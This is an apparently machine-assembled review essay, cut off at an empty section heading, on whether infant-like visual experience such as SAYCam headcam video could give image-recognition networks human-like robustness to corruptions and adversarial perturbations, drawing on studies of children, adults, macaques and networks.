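# Whether human-like visual experience would give neural networks human-like robustness

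## The hypothesis and the two kinds of robustness it has to explain

People recognise objects in conditions that cause errors in many artificial neural networks. A person can recognise a bicycle in fog, through a dirty window or lying on its side, and people seem little affected by the tiny changes to a photograph that make a network misidentify an object. Researchers call this reliability under changed conditions robustness. One explanation is that people acquire it from visual experience, meaning the images a learner receives while growing up or during training, including their content, amount, order and quality. On this hypothesis, the brain's built-in structure matters less than what the child saw, and a neural network that received similar experience would become similarly robust.

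A neural network for vision consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The standard set, ImageNet, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each is a still picture that a photographer chose and framed. A child instead spends years seeing moving, three-dimensional scenes, accompanied by sound and touch. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) list this difference first among four possible reasons why people respond so weakly to image changes that mislead networks. They write that even millions of photographs do not reflect the richness of natural learning environments, so the image statistics that networks learn are probably deficient. They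 do not test this explanation.

### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is innate architecture. The human brain already has a good deal of structure before it receives any images. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that this structure supplies useful assumptions about the world, which let people learn from comparatively little data. They note that some networks need more images than a person could see in a lifetime. The visual cortex also carries signals sideways and backwards between its areas, whereas most image classifiers pass signals forwards only. Borji (2022) suggests in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that this feedback may be the most important thing networks lack, and he would rather look for new kinds of network than keep improving the training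 of existing ones. Wichmann and Geirhos are sceptical about feedback because any network with feedback that runs for a finite time has a forward-only equivalent that computes the same function. This equivalence leaves open whether feedback makes a robust solution easier to learn.

Another rival explanation is the learning objective. An ImageNet classifier learns only to label pictures, while people use vision to reach, walk, avoid obstacles and recognise each other. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work by Mao and others in which training on several tasks at once made networks more resistant to attack on each task. The objective also complicates any test of the experience hypothesis, because a child's visual input arrives mostly without labels. Researchers who train networks on such input therefore often use self-supervised learning, which learns image features without labels, for example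 by matching two views of the same scene. They then usually test what the network has learned with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's features.

The last rival explanation is that people may look robust partly because nobody has been able to attack them properly. The strongest attacks on a network use its weights to calculate which pixels to change. Nobody can do this to a brain, which, as Wichmann and Geirhos put it, "does not provide gradients". This objection applies only to image changes that an attacker optimises, since people and networks can take the same test on fog, noise or odd viewpoints. That is one reason to keep the two kinds of robustness apart.

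### Average error and worst-case error

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that wasn't designed to cause errors. For example, a network that learned the category "banana" from photographs of yellow fruit on kitchen tables might be tested on a picture of green bananas hanging on a plant at dusk. New cameras, artistic styles and places all produce such shifts, and so can much smaller differences. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by faithfully copying the original procedure, networks' accuracy fell by 10–12%, according to Wichmann and Geirhos.

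An image corruption is a degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that does not depend on the network being tested. For example, we could add random noise to the kitchen photograph and show the same noisy picture to any network or person.

A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker optimises against a network to make it err. Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range, and ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, then labelled it an African crocodile. Other perturbations of the same size produced the labels "baseball" and "power drill". People still see bananas in all of the pictures.

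Two different formulas express performance under these changes. For corruptions, the natural measure is average error:

$$E_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x))\neq y\}\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, $D$ the collection of test images and $C$ a set of corruptions. The term in braces counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a distribution shift the formula loses $c$, and $D$ becomes the new collection of images. Worst-case error replaces the average over changes with a maximum:

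$$E_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An image now counts as an error if even one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size may almost never produce such a perturbation, so a network can have a low average error and a worst-case error close to 100%. A network can also have a low worst-case error and a high average error, because heavy blur or a rotation changes pixel values by far more than a small budget allows. Wichmann and Geirhos report that networks trained to resist attacks do particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast images.

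The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the $\ell_2$ norm it is the square root of the summed squared changes. The usual limit for ImageNet is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon=4/255$, which lets the attacker move each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most four steps, or about 1.6% of the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 such values, so a perturbation that changes all of them by the maximum has an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. This conversion helps in comparing experiments that use different norms. Borji objects that neither norm measures what people notice. A slight rotation is nearly invisible to a person but changes the pixel values a lot, while a small pixel change can remove an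 edge that matters for recognition.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel value the effect of a small change on the network's error. The attacker moves all the pixels in the harmful direction, trims the result back into the budget, and repeats. In the widely used method called projected gradient descent, one step is

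$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)$$

where $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the trimming. Attacks of this kind can show that a network is vulnerable, but they cannot show that it is safe, since a better attack might succeed where they failed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give an example of the difference. One of their networks, a ResNet-101, classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly, 46.5% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255, and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a battery of several attacks. It had reached even this level only through adversarial training, in which the developers train on images perturbed by an attack on the current model and keep the correct labels.

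An attacker without access to the weights can build a perturbation against a substitute model and test whether it transfers to the target. Every experiment on worst-case robustness in people and monkeys has had to use a method like this.

### What "human-like" can mean

The simplest target is human accuracy on degraded images. Wichmann and Geirhos summarise experiments in which people and three ImageNet networks sorted pictures into 16 categories under 13 kinds of distortion. Under strong uniform noise, people got 50–60% right while all three networks were at chance (6.25%). Training the networks on one distortion raised them above human accuracy on that distortion but helped little with the others. In a later comparison of 52 networks, with more than 85,000 human trials on 17 datasets, networks trained on at least 14 million images came near human accuracy overall, but none came close on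 low-pass filtering, a form of blur.

Studies that compare only networks usually report mean corruption error, or mCE. It averages error over corruption types and severities and normalises it by a reference model:

$$\text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{c,s}(\text{ref})}$$

$E_{c,s}$ is the error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A lower score is better, and a score of 1, or 100%, means that the network performed the same as the reference.

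Two observers can be equally accurate and still make very different mistakes. Error consistency measures whether they get the same images wrong, after a correction for chance. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then error consistency is $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images, and their error consistency would be zero. Wichmann and Geirhos report that even the best of the 52 networks is only about half as consistent with people as people are with each other.

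A network may also rely on different evidence than a person does. When the shape and texture in an image suggest different objects, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, people answer almost exclusively by shape. ImageNet-trained networks chose the texture in 57.1–82.8% of cases, depending on their architecture. Shape bias is the share of shape-based answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

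Resistance to worst-case perturbations does not by itself make a network judge images as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks confidently classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network agreed with them 48.6–51.3% of the time. Because people always had to choose one of the two answers, the four results had to average about 50%, so they show only that none of the four networks stood out. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people on 67.3% of judgements, while people matched one another on 81.3%.

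### Worst-case robustness in people and macaques

There is no comparable measurement of worst-case robustness in people. Experimenters have instead designed perturbations to fool networks and recorded how they affect human judgements, which gives only a lower bound on human vulnerability.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised perturbations against ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many models tend to transfer better to others. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Their 38 volunteers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between two categories such as cat and dog. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one. As a control, they turned the same perturbation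 upside down before adding it, which preserved its general appearance but broke its alignment with the picture. Viewers made more mistakes with the aligned version, although the difference was only borderline significant for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers had to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted animal more often than chance.

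Wichmann and Geirhos consider this weak evidence of human vulnerability because viewers' baseline accuracy on two-way choices was only about 75%, and the paired categories resembled each other. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still answered correctly. They suggest that feedback in the brain may make unhurried viewers more robust, or that unhurried viewers may remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using forward-only networks.

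Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one of their experiments, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255 they chose the version perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. People could still recognise the pictures, and made relatively few errors when classifying them one at a time, even at 16/255. Perturbations made with two different architectures both influenced people's choices, and the researchers conclude that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistics of natural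 images. This conclusion gives the experience hypothesis some indirect support, because it attributes the resemblance more to the images than to the architecture.

Guessing a network's answer is different from making the same mistake. A person can predict that a network will label a picture of bananas "crocodile" and still see bananas. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and close to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

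Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, went to the neurons themselves. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. For each recording site $i$ they estimated

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

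where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ its usual variation across ordinary pictures. To search for the maximum, they fitted a network to the recorded responses, attacked the network, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey and fitted the network again, over six days. The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50. They were slightly more sensitive than the units of networks with adversarial training, and since the attack worked through an imperfect model, the true sensitivity can only be higher. Perturbations of $\ell_2$ length 10 drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, above the 216 that their favourite categories evoked. At length 1, human observers could hardly tell that anything had changed: they were right 51% of the time, with 50% for guessing.

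Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that a system can be robust even when its single units are sensitive, because the brain may encode an object's category across a large population of neurons. They assume that the monkey itself was not misled, which Guo and colleagues' experiment did not test. Guo and colleagues had left open whether the population corrects for the sensitivity of single neurons or behaviour is less robust than people believe.

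Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), from the same laboratory, then tested behaviour in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed people perturbed pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Perturbations from a standard network hardly affected the answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category. Perturbations designed to make people report one particular wrong category succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. However, people needed perturbations about twice as strong as a second robust network did to show the same disruption.

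These results weaken the assumption that people withstand any small change, and show how much the measured vulnerability depends on the model that guides the attack. They do not show that people fail at the budgets used for networks, because an $\ell_2$ length of 30 is about five times the maximum that 4/255 allows. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and others, note that above a length of 20 one can change what people see by pasting in another object. However, Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in pictures of the target category had no effect within their budget. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no perturbation within 1% per pixel could make a person mistake bananas for a crocodile, but concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

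### Two claims in one hypothesis

The experience hypothesis therefore contains two claims, and evidence may support one without the other. The first is that a network given human-like visual experience would handle natural changes, meaning distribution shifts and corruptions, as well as people do. For corruptions at least, human scores exist, and anyone can give a network the same pictures. The second is that the same experience would make a network resist worst-case perturbations, which are optimised changes within a small budget. The human standard here is uncertain, and a white-box attack on a network is a harder test than any person has taken. If the network fails, experience may not provide this kind of robustness, or people may have less of it than they appear to. It is fairer to build the perturbations on a third model and show them to both the network and people. When Veerabadran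 and colleagues did this at 2/255, the gap between 52% and 85.3% was still wide.

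## Networks trained on infant headcam video

A direct test of the experience hypothesis would need a complete record of what one child saw over several years, which nobody has. The closest substitute is headcam video, recorded by a small camera on the child's head, which approximates what the child sees. Most researchers who train networks on a child's view use SAYCam, a collection of recordings from three children known as S, A and Y.

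### The recordings

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of headcam video from three children in English-speaking families, two in the United States and one in Australia. Each child's mother was a psychologist, and none of the children had siblings during the recording period. S wore the camera from 6 to 30 months of age, A from 8 to 31 months and Y from 7 to 24 months. The families recorded at home, in the car, around the neighbourhood and at work. They planned to record twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random time, until the battery ran out or 90 minutes had passed. They could not always keep to this plan, and most of Y's recordings were made between 7 and 10 in the morning.

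Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, count 194 hours of video from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y, or 472 hours in all, recorded at one to two hours a week from each child. Other counts give S more, such as the 221 hours in Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*. Even 221 hours is only about nine days of continuous video, or eighteen days of waking time if a child is awake for half of each day.

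A child's view is much more repetitive than a collection of photographs. For about a quarter of S's video, annotators had noted what the child was looking at. After cleaning up these notes, Orhan and colleagues had 414 labels. Two of them, "mom" and "book", covered so many more frames than the rest that the researchers dropped both to get a balanced test. Most of the other labels had too few frames to use, which left 26 categories. The researchers also passed equal-sized samples of S's video and ImageNet through a large network and counted the independent dimensions needed to describe the variation in its output. The video needed fewer, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

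What infants see also changes as they grow. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, put cameras on the hats of 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months and found that the faces in view changed over that period. The same three researchers later traced a shift from faces to hands over the first two years. Bambach and others, studying toddlers, noted two more features that might help learning: objects often fill much of the frame because toddlers hold them close, and toddlers see many unusual views of them.

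Headcam video leaves out much of what a child experiences. The camera follows the child's head, but the eyes can look elsewhere. The SAYCam camera covers 109 by 70 degrees with its fisheye lens and only 47 by 36 without it. Its 640 by 480 pixel video has far less detail than the centre of the retina provides, and Orhan and Lake report a lot of motion blur and poor quality in dim light. When a child refused to wear the camera, the parents set it down nearby, so some clips do not show the child's view. SAYCam also begins only at 6 months, after infants' eyesight has already improved greatly.

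A child who picks up a cup, turns it round and feels its shape learns which changes in the image come from its own movement. A network trained on the video receives the images this behaviour produced but has no control over them. Orhan and Lake think the networks could be at a disadvantage or an advantage compared with children. A network that could choose its own views might learn more, but children may be unable to use gradient descent, the very effective learning procedure that trains the networks.

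### Training on one child's video

Orhan and colleagues trained a separate network on each child's recordings, without labels, to see how much a fairly general network could learn from one child. They used MobileNetV2, a compact feedforward network. They took five frames from each second of video, shrank each frame so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, and cut out a 224 by 224 pixel square slightly above the centre to avoid the time stamps at the bottom of some videos.

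Their own training objective was temporal classification. They cut the whole recording into episodes of 288 seconds, each with 1,440 frames, and the network had to work out which episode a given frame came from. For S, at 221 hours, there were about 2,760 episodes. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of 1,280 numbers that the network computes from frame $x$, $e(x)$ the frame's true episode, $N$ the number of episodes and $w_j$ a set of weights for episode $j$, then training reduces

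$$L_{\text{TC}}(x)=-\log\frac{\exp(w_{e(x)}\cdot\phi(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(w_j\cdot\phi(x))}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right episode. Objects and places usually stay the same for minutes, while the angle, position and lighting of the image change from second to second. A network should therefore do well if it ignores the fast changes and keeps the slow features, which are also useful for recognising things. Episodes of about five minutes worked best. However, a wallpaper pattern or the light in a particular room also stays the same for five minutes, so the network can lower its error by learning the background.

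For comparison, the researchers trained other networks with a contrastive objective. The network receives two altered copies of one frame, for example with different colours, and must give them similar outputs while giving different outputs to other frames:

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{k_-}\exp(q\cdot k_-/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the output for one copy, $k_+$ is the output for the other copy, the $k_-$ are outputs for other frames, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how heavily the $k_-$ most similar to $q$ count. In the static version, both copies come from a single frame, so the order of the video doesn't matter. The temporal version also counts the frames immediately before and after as matches.

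After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each network's 1,280 outputs to sort about 58,000 labelled frames from S's video into the 26 categories, such as cat, car, chair and foot. They first split the frames at random, using half to fit the probe and half to test it. This test is easy because a test frame may be almost identical to a frame from one second earlier in the fitting half. To make the test harder, they kept only one frame in ten.

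The network trained by temporal classification labelled 60.4% of S's frames correctly, compared with 49.3% for the temporal contrastive network and 46.6% for the static one. An untrained network with random weights did poorly. A MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet with labels did well, but the temporal classification networks beat it in some of the tests. Networks trained on the videos of A and Y also did well on S's frames, so the result does not depend on training with video from S's own home.

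The ranking reverses on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With a linear probe, the temporal classification networks trained on video from S, A and Y reached 20.9%, 18.1% and 17.6% accuracy, and the static contrastive network trained on video from S reached 16.4%. An untrained network reached 1.2%, and the same architecture usually reaches about 72% when trained on ImageNet itself. The headcam network therefore learned a lot from the child's video, but it matched an ImageNet network only on pictures that resembled its own training images. This difference between the two tests is important for the adversarial result below.

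### Infant video compared with other video

Orhan and Lake repeated the experiment with larger networks and better methods. They compared three ways of learning without labels on nine tasks, including sorting objects, recognising places and outlining objects. The best method was DINO, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that sees a differently altered version of the same frame. They scored each network's performance as a percentage of that of a network trained with DINO on all of ImageNet.

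| Training images | Average score on nine tasks (full ImageNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| All three children | 70.2 |
| Adult headcams (Ego4D), 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Short YouTube clips (Kinetics), 200 hours | 74.5 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The standard errors were between 6 and 8 for every network except the one with random weights, so most of the differences among the video datasets could be chance. Networks trained on video from the three children scored about the same as one trained on adults' headcam video, and one trained on YouTube clips scored slightly better than any trained on a child's video. Orhan and Lake point out that children's video may have advantages that broad averages like these hide. But at this scale, there's little sign that a child's point of view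 provides better training images than someone else's.

At five frames a second, S's recordings contain about 3.5 million frames, and training on them worked about as well as training on roughly 128,000 ImageNet photographs. The photographs are more varied and usually have their subject in the middle. Whether more hours of video would close the gap depends on how performance grows with the amount of data.

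The age of the infant may matter as well. Researchers have divided headcam video by the infants' age, trained networks on the parts in different orders and tested how well the networks recognised actions in other videos. Networks that began with the youngest infants' video did best, probably because that video is slower and simpler. However, these tests used ordinary clips, so they did not measure robustness to corruptions or attacks.

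### Tests with natural changes

Several of these studies also tested robustness to natural transformations. The 2020 study used Toybox, a set of videos of 360 toys and models from 12 categories moving and rotating in front of the camera. One version of the test measured whether the probe could recognise familiar toys from new views. In a harder version, the probe trained on 27 examples of each category and had to recognise three new ones. The temporal classification networks did well on both, which Orhan and colleagues take as evidence that their networks tolerate natural transformations. The first version is a mild test, though, because the probe trained on other frames from the same 20-second clips.

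Recognising objects against new backgrounds is a harder test. Orhan and Lake used CORe50, a dataset that shows 50 objects against the same 11 backgrounds. They trained the probe on six of the backgrounds and tested it on the other five. A network that used only the background would get about 2% right, which is chance. The networks trained on headcam video did worse than the network trained on all of ImageNet, and their attention spread further beyond the objects. Similarly, when the 2020 network recognised a cat, it usually relied on an area larger than the cat.

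This weakness matters for the hypothesis because people rarely fail to recognise a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. Orhan and Lake found the same weakness in networks trained on small subsets of ImageNet. They suggest that a network may need to see objects against many backgrounds before it learns to separate the objects from the backgrounds. A child who spends most of the day in one home sees few backgrounds, and the recordings contain only a small sample of those. If the suggestion is right, children must either see many more backgrounds than SAYCam captures or have some other way of doing this.

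Orhan and Lake's nine tasks also covered 17 altered versions of ImageNet, with alterations including noise, changed colours, silhouettes and pictures redrawn in an artistic style. However, DINO itself blurs, crops and changes the colours of the training images. If a DINO network handles blur well, that is partly because of this artificial blurring, which the child never saw.

Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, avoided most of this problem by using a masked autoencoder, which needs only random cropping and mirroring. This method hides a large part of the input and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels. They trained two networks of the same architecture, with 633 million parameters, on S's video. The first was trained on clips of 16 frames, about 4.3 seconds long, with 90% of each clip hidden, and the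 second on single frames with 80% hidden. The researchers then trained both networks further on 2% of ImageNet's labelled pictures, about 25 per category. This helps the networks more than a linear probe does, because it adjusts all of their weights.

The video network got 69% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and the image network got 57%. On the 17 altered sets, they got 34% and 30%. The video network's lead was largest on pictures in an artistic style (12 points), sketches (9 points) and silhouettes (4 points), all of which preserve an object's shape but remove most of its texture. The researchers conclude that the video network learned more robust representations that may depend more on shape.

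The accuracies support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. On altered pictures, the video network kept about 49% of its ordinary accuracy, and the image network kept about 53%. A network that recognises more ordinary pictures will normally recognise more altered ones too, but the video network's lead on altered pictures was smaller than its lead on ordinary ones would suggest. The comparison is rough because the two accuracies may not be on the same scale. The researchers also say the different amounts of hiding, 80% and 90%, might explain some of the difference. Both networks saw the same child's recordings, so the experiment provides evidence about how a network uses video but little evidence about whether infant video is better than other video.

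Most of the newer work with child-view video has aims other than robustness. Networks usually go through SAYCam many times in shuffled order, while a child sees each moment once. For example, CVCL, a network that learns to match frames with the words spoken around the child, went through its training data up to 400 times. *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories* (2021) came closer to a child's experience by presenting 164 hours of S's video in order. The network still went through the recording 16 times, and it did worse than the 2020 temporal classification network, which could draw frames at random from the whole video. Yang and Ren (2025) propose Memory Storyboard, a method for learning from a continuous stream, which is a different problem from robustness. It groups similar neighbouring frames into segments, stores some of them and mixes them back into later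 training, and it compares both single frames and whole segments.

*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* uses "robustness" in another sense. It examines whether a network can learn words from the recordings of each of the three SAYCam children, not only from S's. *Objects Before Words* (2026) comes closer to natural robustness. It presents BabyMind, a network that receives candidate objects already separated from the background and follows them through several frames while it learns words. BabyMind beat CVCL by 2.6 percentage points on a test with S's frames, and it also did better on pictures from outside SAYCam of things whose names it had learned. The reported gains concern new pictures, not attacks. Since both networks learned from S's recordings, the improvement came from building knowledge about objects into the method, which fits the innate-structure explanation at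 least as well as the experience hypothesis.

Better recordings may change some of these results. Long and others have designed a camera, BabyView, to record children's surroundings in higher quality than SAYCam did. Sharper video would help researchers find out which of the weaknesses above come from a child's view and which from SAYCam's cameras.

### The test with attacks

In *Are Models Trained on Temporally-Continuous Data Streams More Adversarially Robust?*, Kong and Norcia (2021) directly tested the second claim of the hypothesis. Newborn chicks learn to recognise objects from more viewpoints when the images they see change smoothly over time, so Kong and Norcia asked whether networks trained on smooth, natural video would also be harder to attack. They compared networks trained on SAYCam frames with networks trained on ImageNet, attacking both on the task of sorting labelled SAYCam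 frames into 26 categories. The SAYCam networks were more robust across several training objectives. Kong and Norcia recommend putting more effort into building datasets that resemble what infants see.

This result is striking because it appears to show that infant-like images protect a network against worst-case perturbations without adversarial training. But it comes from a single workshop paper, and Kong and Norcia do not report the attack, perturbation budget or accuracy in the abstract. Without these, it is unclear whether the SAYCam networks withstood an attack at the usual budget of 4/255 or only did slightly better than networks that failed almost completely.

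A bigger doubt is that the labelled test frames come from SAYCam, the same source as the training images of the networks that did better. If the training images included S's recordings, those networks had already been trained on many of the test scenes, though without labels. The ImageNet networks were tested on blurry, badly lit indoor scenes that looked very different from their training photographs.

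Familiar images can raise accuracy under attack even if the network is no less sensitive to small changes. Suppose a network gives each category $k$ a score $z_k(x)$ for image $x$, and $y$ is the correct category. The margin over a rival category is $m_k(x)=z_y(x)-z_k(x)$, and the network errs when any margin falls below zero. Under a small $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker can lower the margin by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m_k(x)\|_1$, where the last term adds up how strongly the margin responds to each pixel value. The smallest budget that causes an error is therefore about

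$$\varepsilon^*(x)\approx\min_{k\neq y}\frac{m_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_k(x)\|_1}$$

A network can raise $\varepsilon^*$ by lowering the bottom of this fraction, so that its scores respond less to small changes, which is the kind of robustness the experience hypothesis predicts. It can also raise $\varepsilon^*$ by increasing the top, so that it separates the 26 categories more clearly, and training on similar images tends to have this effect. For example, suppose two networks' margins respond equally strongly to the pixels, with a total response of 500 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. If their margins on a certain frame are 4 and 2, the first network fails at a budget of about 2/255 and the second at about 1/255. At any budget between these values, only the first looks robust, although both are equally sensitive.

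Differences in accuracy on unaltered frames can also distort comparisons of robustness. If one network gets 60% of unaltered frames right and 30% under attack, and another gets 40% and 20%, the first is more accurate under attack, but both have lost half of their correct answers. A gap on unaltered frames is plausible, because the best SAYCam networks in the 2020 experiments were sometimes more accurate than the ImageNet network on these same frames.

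Image quality could also play a part. Headcam frames contain less fine detail than typical ImageNet photographs because of the camera's low resolution and motion blur. A network trained on them may come to rely less on fine detail, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. That would be a real gain in robustness, but it would come from blur, which an adult's low-quality camera could also produce, and not from smoothness over time or an infant's point of view. The paper's title refers to temporal continuity, but its comparison changes continuity, subject matter, variety, viewpoint and image quality all at once.

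The most useful control would test each network on both headcam frames and photographs. Researchers would train one copy of an architecture on SAYCam and another on the same number of ImageNet photographs, using the same training objective, then fit a probe for each network on each dataset. They would attack all four network and dataset combinations with the same strong white-box attack at several perturbation budgets, and report both the accuracy lost and the accuracy remaining. If the SAYCam network were also more robust on photographs, its robustness would be general. If each network were more robust on the kind of image it was trained on, familiarity would explain the result.

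Some further experiments would separate the remaining explanations. Both networks could be tested on Toybox, which neither had trained on. A third network could train on ImageNet photographs blurred and shrunk to the quality of headcam frames. If it caught up with the SAYCam network, image quality would probably explain the SAYCam network's advantage. Training a network on the same length of adult headcam video, as Orhan and Lake did for comparison, would show whether the infant's viewpoint adds anything. Training on A's video and testing on S's frames would remove the advantage of having seen the same home, although the type of camera would still be the same.

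Orhan and Lake and the 2024 video study tested their networks on altered images but did not run adversarial attacks, so neither could settle whether infant video helps against worst-case perturbations. The only evidence that it does is one comparison on images that favoured the infant-trained networks.

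## How much visual experience children have and how much networks need

A five-year-old has been awake for more than 20,000 hours, while the networks in the previous section learned from at most a few hundred hours of headcam video. Their weaknesses may therefore come from too little experience, even if it was the right kind. To check this, researchers have estimated how much children see before they become robust and how quickly networks improve with more experience.

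### How children cope with distorted pictures

If robustness builds up over years of looking, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this prediction on 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, nine adults and five networks. Children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a knife, a bear or a clock. Some pictures were distorted, which the researchers explained to the children by saying that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on them or left them out in the rain.

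The salt-and-pepper noise turned 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels black or white. The "rain" was an eidolon distortion, which shifts a picture's details out of place by an amount the experimenter chooses. Each child took part in only one experiment, 48 with noise, 46 with eidolons and 52 with pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects.

Older children were more accurate than younger ones, and the biggest gain came between the group aged 4 to 6 and the group aged 7 to 9. However, the youngest children were already less accurate on undistorted pictures. To separate the two effects, Huber and colleagues divided each group's accuracy at distortion level $d$ by its accuracy without distortion:

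$$A_{\text{norm}}(d)=\frac{A(d)}{A(0)}$$

Children aged 4 to 6 lost about the same share of their clean-picture accuracy as adults did under noise, and only slightly more under eidolon distortion. For example, a child who drops from 70% on clean pictures to 49% on noisy ones and an adult who drops from 95% to 66.5% would both keep 70% of their clean accuracy. The researchers conclude that human robustness is "essentially in place by the age of five".

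The normalised measure can make weak observers look more robust than they are. Someone who guesses at random gets 6.25% right at every level of distortion, and so keeps 100% of their accuracy. Huber and colleagues point this out and also report absolute accuracy. On distorted pictures, the youngest children still had higher absolute accuracy than the two networks trained on ImageNet, but lower than older children and adults.

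Much of the youngest children's deficit came from particular categories. They recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but they were almost as good as adults at aeroplanes. Huber and colleagues infer that young children know fewer categories but recognise the ones they know robustly. That fits the accuracy data, though children might also find a few categories harder for reasons unrelated to learning, for example because they confuse small icons.

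The design limits the comparison in several ways. Each experiment had only three adults. Adults completed all the trials, while children could stop after any block of 20, and the youngest completed on average about a third of the trials or fewer. The researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, to spare the children frustration. This probably helped people more than networks, because nobody removed the pictures that networks found hard.

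### Which cues children use and which mistakes they make

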